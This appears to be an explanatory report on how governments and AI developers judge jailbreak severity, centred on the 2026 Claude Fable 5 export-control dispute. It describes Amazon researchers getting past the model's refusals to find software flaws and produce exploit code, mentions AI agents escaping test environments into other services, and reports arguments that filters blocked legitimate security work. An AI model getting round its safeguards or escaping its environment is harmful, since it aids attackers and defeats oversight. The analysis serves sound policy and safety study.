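# When governments and AI developers disagree about how serious a safety vulnerability is

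## What is in dispute when a safeguard fails

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build AI models that can write software, explain chemistry and search a program for security holes. Safeguards are the measures they use to try to keep those models from helping with harmful tasks, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past them. When someone finds a jailbreak and tells the authorities, the government and the developer each have to judge how serious it is, and they can reach very different conclusions. In June 2026, CNN's Hadas Gold reported in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* that the Trump administration had put an export ban on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that the company thought was too minor to warrant one. Regulators had similar disputes with the makers of cars and pacemakers, and with the operators of nuclear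 plants, before they had them with AI developers.

A good deal of the confusion comes from the word "serious", which covers several separate matters.

### How developers stack safeguards

A hypothetical company, Larch, sells a model called Heron to two million subscribers. Heron is good at finding flaws in software, a skill that is dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. A water company could use a list of flaws in its pump controllers to fix them, and an attacker could use the same list to cut off a town's water. Larch decides that Heron should not give such lists to the general public.

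The safeguard starts with refusal training. Larch shows the model many requests for flaws in pump controllers and rewards it for declining, until it usually declines similar requests. But nobody can train a model on every way of asking, so the model may still give a helpful answer to a request unlike the training examples.

Larch therefore adds a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Because the classifier is separate from Heron, wording that gets past one may not get past the other. Larch has to choose the score that triggers a block. A low threshold will block requests from students and the water company's own engineers, while a high one will let harmful requests through. Anthropic, which set its threshold low, conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that many users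 had complained about overly broad safeguards.

Access limits restrict who can use a model, regardless of what they type. Larch could sell an unrestricted Heron to forty vetted water utilities and give everyone else the version with filters. According to Gold, Anthropic did roughly this when it gave a select group of partners the full version of a model called Mythos and gave the public Fable 5, the version with guardrails.

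Monitoring detects jailbreaks after the fact when the other layers miss them. Larch stores conversations, checks them for signs that someone got past its safeguards, closes the account and trains the classifier on the new wording. Customers tend to dislike having their data stored. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks, and said that the change had real drawbacks for its relationships with customers.

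Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that Larch's refusal training misses one harmful request in 20, and its classifier misses one in 50 of those. If the two miss independently, one harmful request in 1,000 gets an answer. But a determined person can try 1,000 differently worded requests, and then the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. If monitoring closes the account after 20 tries, the chance falls to about 2 percent, at least until the person opens another account. Even these figures understate the risk, because they assume the layers miss independently, and someone building a jailbreak looks for wording that defeats both at once.

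An attacker needs to succeed only once, so the developer has to stop every attempt. Anthropic wrote that it suspects perfect jailbreak resistance "is not currently possible for any model provider". It said that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour and little else. It also said that someone will probably eventually find universal jailbreaks, which unblock a wide range of harmful behaviours. Anthropic said it aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to rely on monitoring for the rest.

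Anthropic has an obvious interest in this claim, since it is hard to blame one company for a failure that no company can avoid. The statement also presents the claim as a suspicion and offers no proof. Still, the arithmetic above also suggests it, and perfection would be an odd standard for a product that has to answer freely worded questions. It is harder to decide how often, and how badly, a model may fail before someone ought to withdraw it, and the claim does not help settle that question.

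### Measuring the failure

Suppose a security researcher finds wording that gets Heron to list the flaws in one make of pump controller. The wording doesn't work for other makes, so the jailbreak is narrow. Heron names four flaws. The manufacturer published and fixed all four last year, and no pump has stopped.

The demonstrated impact of a weakness is the harm, or the harmful output, that someone has shown it to produce. Here that is a list of four old flaws. Potential misuse is the harm that capable and hostile users could cause with the weakness, whether or not anyone has done so. A group with its own engineers might adapt the wording to other controllers, or look for water plants that never installed the fixes. Nobody has seen this happen. Any estimate of potential misuse depends as much on facts about the group and the plants as on facts about Heron.

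Exposure is how many people can exploit the weakness, and how easily. If the wording that gets past the safeguard is a single sentence anyone can copy, two million subscribers can use it. If a specialist needs three weeks to reproduce the weakness, or it exists only in the version Larch sells to forty utilities, exposure is far smaller. Exposure can change within a day if somebody posts the wording online or Larch blocks it.

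Capability gain (many writers say "uplift") is what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond what existing tools and models already provide. Those tools and models are the baseline. No rule fixes which ones to include, and the measured gain depends heavily on the choice. If a free scanning program finds the same four flaws, and a rival company's model does too without a jailbreak, then Heron has added no knowledge relative to that baseline. It may have added speed, though. If an engineer with the scanner needs three days for each plant and Heron needs ten minutes, the work of checking 200 plants falls from 600 days to about 33 hours. And if only an engineer can understand the scanner's output, while Heron explains each flaw in plain language, a novice gains more than an expert.

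Comparing Heron with the rival's model can miss a gradual increase in risk. Each new model may add very little to the one before it, and then becomes part of the baseline for the next. A long run of releases could all pass this test while attackers' tools became much more powerful. Saying that other models can do the same thing is therefore a good answer to the charge that Heron in particular made things worse, but it is unlikely to satisfy someone who thinks the other models are also a problem.

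### Four questions

An argument about how serious a jailbreak is usually mixes up these:

1. Did the safeguard fail?
2. What did the failure give the user?
3. Who could exploit it?
4. What should the developer or the government do about it?

Larch and the ministry responsible for water agree at once that the safeguard failed. Both have read the transcript, and Larch had said that Heron would refuse such requests.

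Larch and the ministry disagree about what the user got. Larch points to four published flaws and a free scanner. The ministry is thinking about the ten minutes and what the next hundred prompts might produce. Both can be right, because Larch is describing demonstrated impact and the ministry is describing potential misuse.

Larch and the ministry disagree about who could exploit the weakness. Larch searches its records and finds three accounts that used the wording, all belonging to researchers. The ministry is thinking of a foreign military unit that has spent the past year mapping water plants. Larch then proposes to retrain the classifier by Friday, but the ministry wants Heron offline until someone has tested it on every other make of controller. Larch objects that the forty utilities would lose the tool they use to find their own vulnerabilities. The ministry thinks the testing justifies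 a few weeks without it.

The two sides can disagree even when both are honest and have their facts right, because they use different evidence and baselines and differ over which error they would rather make. Agreeing on how serious the failure is would not settle what to do about it. Larch and the ministry might both come to think the leak is grave and still choose the retrained classifier, because it fixes the vulnerability by Friday.

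Two common remarks in these arguments settle less than the people making them suppose. "The jailbreak is real" addresses only whether the safeguard failed. "Nobody has come to harm" is about demonstrated impact, and someone worried about potential misuse already accepts it. According to Gold, the two sides in the Fable 5 dispute agreed that there was a jailbreak but disagreed about how serious it was.

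### What each side can see

Larch, the developer, has the usage logs and the model itself. It can count the accounts that used the wording and read Heron's replies to them. It can also run the prompt a thousand times with small changes, switch the classifier off to see how much difference it made, and examine the computations inside the model. A government needs Larch's help, or a legal power to compel it, to do any of this.

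The government has intelligence on adversaries. Its agencies may know who is trying to break into water plants, what tools those people already have, and which plants still run the old software. This information bears on both potential misuse and the baseline. If the foreign unit already has better tools than Heron, the jailbreak gives it nothing, even if the transcript looks alarming. If the unit is less skilled than Larch assumes, a list that Larch's engineers find unremarkable could help it a great deal.

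Officials often cannot share such knowledge without revealing how they got it. Anthropic complained that the letter suspending Fable 5 "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". When the government gives no details, outsiders cannot tell whether it has strong secret evidence or hardly any.

Developers' knowledge of their own systems has gaps too. In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, met Portuguese journalists to discuss AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which had broken out of test environments and into other companies' services. She said the developers sometimes seemed unaware of what their own agents were doing, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The Commission itself had learned of some cases from the press,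 ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. Those incidents were not jailbreaks, but a developer that can overlook an intrusion by its own agents can presumably also overlook a customer's successful jailbreak. A statement such as "we found three accounts in our logs" is therefore only as reliable as the developer's search.

### Who can order what

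By mid-2026, the US federal government had few options between a request and a ban. According to Gold, the administration had replaced mandatory safety reporting thresholds with voluntary frameworks. A June 2026 executive order asked companies to share their most advanced models with the government for cybersecurity vetting before release, but companies could refuse. When the government did compel a company to act, it used an export control, which restricts passing sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic said that the Fable 5 directive barred access by all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including its own staff, and that it had to switch the model off for all customers to comply.

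An order of this type governs who may use a model. It does not cover repairing the classifier, which is what Larch would most like to discuss. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University whom Gold quotes, accepts that national security requires discretion but objects to "the absence of any meaningful process". Some states have their own rules. California, for example, requires AI companies to issue risk frameworks and report safety issues.

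The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which underlie many different products, and the Commission's AI Office supervises their providers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyber offence and loss of control, and that the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to EUbusiness, providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so any baseline of existing models will include some that are not yet under the same obligations as the newest ones.

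If Larch sold Heron in Europe, the AI Office would probably begin by talking to the company. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with providers as a first tool of choice, before formal powers. The mildest formal power is a request for information, which must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline and warn of possible fines. Larch's logs would be an obvious thing to request.

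If the answers were insufficient, or if the Office wanted to investigate a systemic risk, it could run its own tests on Heron. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, allows it to appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including source code. The Office would then no longer have to take Larch's word for what the jailbreak yields, which would partly close the gap in knowledge.

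According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. It may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the evaluation condition applies only to the milder request. A recall need only be "necessary and appropriate", the general test for every measure in the article. Larch could also offer commitments during a dialogue, and the Commission could make them binding and close the matter.

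A provider that intentionally or negligently refuses information, access or a requested measure risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Larch could face a fine of up to €60 million if its turnover were €2 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

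By early December 2026 the Commission had used the mildest of its powers, the request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests from late August. One covered the safety and security of models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the companies had answered the safety questions and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the escaped agents, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since.

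It is unclear whether the Act covers such escapes, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out in October. The Commission seems inclined to test the question. According to Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026), Bloomberg News reported on 4 December, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month. Neither Newpost nor ECO mentions a fine or a request to withdraw a model. The incidents they describe involve agents that got out of tests. For a jailbreak like the one in Heron, the Commission would instead have to decide whether four flaws that the manufacturer fixed last year can amount to a "serious and substantiated concern".

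## The Claude Fable 5 suspension of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that invited AI companies to show the government their most capable models before releasing them. Ten days later his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off Fable 5 for everyone. The order is public and Bloomberg published the letter, but most of what is known about the discussions between officials and the company on the day it was sent comes from anonymous sources.

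### A voluntary scheme and an early release

Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, secured this provision because he associates licensing with regulatory capture, in which big firms shape the rules in their own favour.

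The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Administration officials later claimed in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had failed to "honor" the order. According to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case. It is unclear what honouring the order required in practice, because the agencies still had more than seven weeks to design the scheme.

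Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is the version for selected partners, who belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. It also said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards.

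It is unclear whether the government agreed to the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says the company notified the government of the release several times and the government did not object. Two days later, Axios reported that the company claimed to have had explicit approval. That is a stronger claim, and such approval would be odd under an order that disclaims preclearance.

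Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe a second dispute, over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, some officials already wanted export controls, and the jailbreak gave them an opportunity to impose them.

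### Amazon's report

The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. By Anthropic's account, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The core of the dispute was whether this was serious, and the two sides never agreed.

According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of Anthropic's competitors. This account comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon,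 which does not discuss such conversations.

Only Anthropic received a letter. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. By that reasoning, the power of the underlying model mattered more than what this jailbreak had extracted from it.

### The calls of 12 June

Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, and users lost access at about 10 p.m. Both times are fairly well established, but what happened in the hours before the letter is disputed.

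Sacks gave the government's version under his own name in a post on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks wrote that Amodei declined and that the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly". His account is second-hand, since he introduced it as what he believed to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government. That weakens the advantage a named source would normally have over an anonymous one.

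*The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who delivered an ultimatum to take the models down that day or face a ban on foreign users. The table shows where the accounts differ.

| Point | Government side | Anthropic side |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Hours of talks from early Friday (unnamed official, Axios) | A call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline (unnamed source, Axios) |
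| The request | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Sacks, by name, Tom's Hardware) | Take Fable 5 down; no details of the problem (unnamed source, Fox Business) |
| The answer | "We're not going to do anything" (unnamed source, Axios) | No refusal to fix anything (unnamed source, Fox Business) |
| Reaching Amodei | The company said he was at a wellness retreat and out of reach (unnamed official, Fox Business) | No retreat; he was on the phone within an hour (unnamed sources, Fox Business and Hindustan Times) |

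The 90-minute deadline appears in nearly every report. The reporters who give a source cite someone close to Anthropic, so the repetition adds little evidence that the deadline existed. Anthropic did not mention a deadline in its statement that night. If the source is right, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived.

Both sides accept that officials wanted the models offline on Friday and that Anthropic argued against it. Part of the conflict is over whether to call this a refusal. An official who has asked for an immediate withdrawal will call it one, while a company that is still asking for details can say it hasn't refused anything.

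The administration's statements conflict on whether a repair would have been enough. Sacks wrote that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. An official had earlier told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. No change to Fable 5 could have met that condition. Either the administration changed its aim overnight or its members had different aims. A repair was also not feasible in 90 minutes, since the one officials eventually accepted took more than two weeks of work and negotiation. Of the two options in "fix it or withdraw it", only withdrawal was therefore possible that Friday.

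Anthropic could still have paused Fable 5 for a weekend while it asked what the problem was. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if the company had moved to fix or pause the model, "this would have never happened". In hindsight, a short voluntary pause would have harmed Anthropic much less than the shutdown did. The Hindustan Times story suggests that Amodei did not want to make a snap decision because he had few details and ran a company worth nearly $1 trillion.

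Two other claims have thin support. The first is Fox Business's report that five more companies had found a way to Fable 5's full cyber abilities. Axios reported only that at least five other companies had called officials, and Anthropic understood that the government had received a single potential jailbreak. The second claim is that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes this to one unnamed person. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, according to Tom's Hardware, that the White House had not raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have had a motive they did not mention.

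### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

Lutnick's letter restricted Fable 5 without banning it outright. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times.

The term "foreign person" caused most of the damage. It means, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If a company in Chicago gives the technology to a Canadian engineer in the same office, the law treats this as shipping it to Canada.

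Anthropic therefore needed to know each user's nationality to keep serving Americans. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French student in Boston has an American one. Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Herrera and Nolan report that the letter also warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic switched both models off for all users and left its other models running.

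The government may have wanted the models taken offline from the start. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official says that Amodei realised the letter meant taking the models offline and phoned Lutnick that night, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal. The story rests on one unnamed official, but that official had little reason to invent it, because it makes the order harder to defend. If it is accurate, Lutnick used an export law to stop Americans from using an American product, presumably because he had no law available to order a recall.

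### The legal authority

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inform a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The second provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

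Reuters saw the letter. Its story, published by iTnews as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, says Lutnick warned that Anthropic's models could be used by, or diverted to, military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern. News Times reports that he gave no facts to support the warning.

The first difficulty is that a rule about military spies in a short list of countries does not obviously justify a licence requirement for a Danish hospital. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the public record gives the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for responding with a requirement that covers every foreign person in the world.

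It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives a reply, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown points out that the opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

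Commerce could argue that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because someone who sends a model enough questions can use the answers to train a copy, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to recovering a program's source code, which programmers write, from its object code, which computers run. An expert can do this with considerable work, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If that kind of extraction does not count, distillation probably should not either.

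*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers a more promising argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 gave a user the information needed to build a controlled cyber weapon, the answer itself might be controlled technology, and the user would plainly have received it. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, and as the Harvard Law Review essay objects, he did not specify which controlled items they would help to make. An order limited to particular outputs would have been easier to defend and closer to what Amazon had reported.

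Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter was public, thought the authority was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a legal software company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order vacated. The government withdrew the controls a week later, which probably made the case much less urgent.

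### The missing procedure

An "is informed" letter is designed to be quick and private, but the Export Control Reform Act requires an interagency and public notice process for interim controls on emerging technology. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated 18 June, House members asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, what basis it claimed for bypassing it.

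S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, confirmed at a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and said that "is informed" letters did not need one. He may well be right about the letters, but his answer does not address the notice rules the House members had cited, which belong to the other provision.

Kessler also said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. A US official had separately told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. In these reports, neither official gives the test results or says whether the tests came before the letter.

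The letter did not breach the executive order's promise about licensing, because Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises and does not affect export law. But Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's pathway. His statement gives developers good reason to treat the voluntary scheme as compulsory.

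### From impasse to release

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan understood the talks to have ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. Meanwhile, nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions, according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. At the end of that week, Axios published an interview in which Trump said he no longer saw the company as a national security threat. Gold quotes him as saying, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." The controls stayed in place for another 11 days.

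The talks covered Anthropic's conduct as well as its software. Some officials wanted the company to acknowledge that it could have handled the launch and its dealings with the White House better, according to people familiar with the talks cited in the Hindustan Times story. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, went line by line with government specialists through how the models behave under stress, a source told Axios. The US official in the same article said Anthropic arrived wanting to prove that it had already resolved everything. CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more.

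Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. He dropped the licence requirement for the organisations on an attached list and for their foreign employees. Mayer Brown adds that Anthropic's foreign staff were exempt and that the letter did not change the controls on Fable 5.

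The government may have freed Mythos 5 before Fable 5, which had more safeguards, because it was worried mainly about exposure. It knew who the Mythos 5 partners were but could not know who would use Fable 5. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in much the same way, to a short list of partners, at the government's request, though it had received no such letter.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). In a post on X quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" suggests licensing, which the June order had disclaimed. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

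### The new classifier and the terms of release

The technical fix was a safety classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic sets a low threshold for blocking, which means some harmless requests are blocked too. It calls these requests a safety margin, and said it had made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It regarded the reported behaviour as a borderline case, the kind of task its safeguards block out of caution even though it is unlikely to be dangerous.

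Anthropic said the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It said that in the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. CyberScoop gives the rate as 99.9 percent, which would mean a tenth as many misses as 99 percent. Both figures cover only one known technique and don't measure how well the classifier blocks new ones.

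Anthropic conceded that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It did not say how much more often, so outsiders cannot weigh this drawback against the 99 percent figure. When Fable 5 blocks a request, users see a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead. Anthropic's own tests had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. If those tests are right, the fix did more to restore the government's confidence than to keep information about the vulnerabilities from anyone.

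CAISI's view is known only second-hand. Anthropic wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI had found the company's first changes inadequate. These accounts could both be true, since safeguards can be very strong and still fall short of what an agency demands. But if CAISI did think that highly of the original safeguards, it is harder to see which evaluation Kessler meant when he defended the letter. Lutnick confirmed in his post that the government had examined Fable 5 before its return, but he gave no findings.

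Anthropic also published four commitments to the government:

- Officials will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them, with Anthropic staff to help with the testing.
- The company will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
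- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Separately, it began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

Anthropic said the commitments partly reflected work it was already doing, and it had been giving officials models to test for nearly two years. The early access resembles what the June order had invited companies to offer, but Anthropic also gave early access to the safeguards, which the order does not mention. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he did not elaborate, so it is unclear whether the company promised anything beyond its public list.

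## The arguments for and against calling the Fable 5 weakness serious

Anthropic and the government agreed on a repair but not on how serious the weakness had been. Officials had spent much of June describing the jailbreak as a threat to national security, while Anthropic still described it as minor on the day the controls ended. Most of the arguments on both sides depend on what Amazon's researchers got the model to produce, and few people outside the companies and the government have seen their paper.

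### What Fable 5 gave the researchers

The fullest public account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic privately sent her the paper and asked for her opinion. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The paper was still not public in mid-June, according to TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026).

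By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems. Once the researchers got past the refusal, the model repaired the code, and they turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs in several manual steps. She told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, that those scripts could be turned into proof-of-concept code, which shows that a flaw is exploitable. Anthropic gives a slightly less favorable account of its model, saying that in one case Fable 5 produced such code itself. The difference matters because the more the researchers did by hand, the more skill an attacker would need.

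In her post, Moussouris denies that the behaviour was a bypass, but she told TechCrunch that the method "is a guardrail bypass technique", as quoted in Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*. The two statements are consistent if she means that Fable 5 gave help its safeguards were designed to withhold, and that they should never have been designed to withhold it. On that reading, she objects to where Anthropic drew the line. Fable 5 refused a request and then supplied much of the same information, so there was a jailbreak, and the dispute is over how useful it was to an attacker.

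### Availability elsewhere

Anthropic's main argument is that a jailbreak is only as serious as the capabilities it adds, and that attackers could already get everything in Amazon's report from other models. If both premises are true, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new.

Anthropic's evidence for the second premise was a comparison in which several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tested eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, on the one exploit demonstration, and all eight could produce it. Kimi matters most here because it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so a US export order cannot withdraw it.

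Anthropic published these results without the test data, so outsiders cannot see how many attempts each model needed or what hints it had. At first the company was not sure it was testing the right thing. Its 12 June statement originally said it had reviewed "the report", wording that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) preserved. The version now on Anthropic's site refers to a report that the company believes is the basis of the order. By 30 June Anthropic had gone through the report with Amazon and the government, which mostly removes that doubt. Moussouris, who had read the paper, also said other models could find the bugs it describes.

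So the second premise is probably true of the output in the report, but the comparison used an easy test. A test that eight models of very different strength all pass can't be used to distinguish strong models from weak ones. Flaws in public catalogues may be even easier, since a model may have read about them in training. Fable 5 runs on a model that Anthropic says finds and exploits vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model". The comparison shows that this output was of almost no use to an attacker, but not what the same jailbreak would have produced from harder code.

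### Narrowness

Amodei made a different argument on the calls of 12 June. According to the Politico story *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), he told officials that a specific bypass does not carry the same risk as one that removes all the safeguards. The premises are that this technique unlocked one kind of help, and that an attacker needs many kinds to do serious damage.

Anthropic later distinguished minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. A minor jailbreak gets help that the classifier blocks only as a precaution, or sometimes help that is ambiguous. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor and said nobody had found a universal one.

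A jailbreak can be narrow in one sense and broad in another. Help with finding flaws is a single behaviour, but it applies to any program the user can paste in, from a hobbyist's website to a bank's payment system. A jailbreak that unlocked one recipe for one poison would be narrow in both senses. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, points to a practical limit in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He says a user could not give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs billions of devices, and ask for all its security bugs. He adds that Amazon does not claim otherwise.

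The exploit demonstration also does not fit neatly into Anthropic's classification, in which finding vulnerabilities is an ambiguous request and building a chain of exploits is a clearly harmful one. Code that exploits a single flaw falls somewhere between. Anthropic still calls the demonstration minor because even Haiku 4.5 could write such code, so here its argument that the weakness is narrow depends on its argument that the capability is already available in other models.

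### Dual use

A third argument, which security professionals pressed harder than Anthropic did, is that defenders need to find flaws, fix them and check that the fixes hold. Moussouris called this the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defence, and concluded that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairs. Willison agreed, arguing that security holes are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. On this view, the jailbreak restored a legitimate use that an overcautious filter had blocked.

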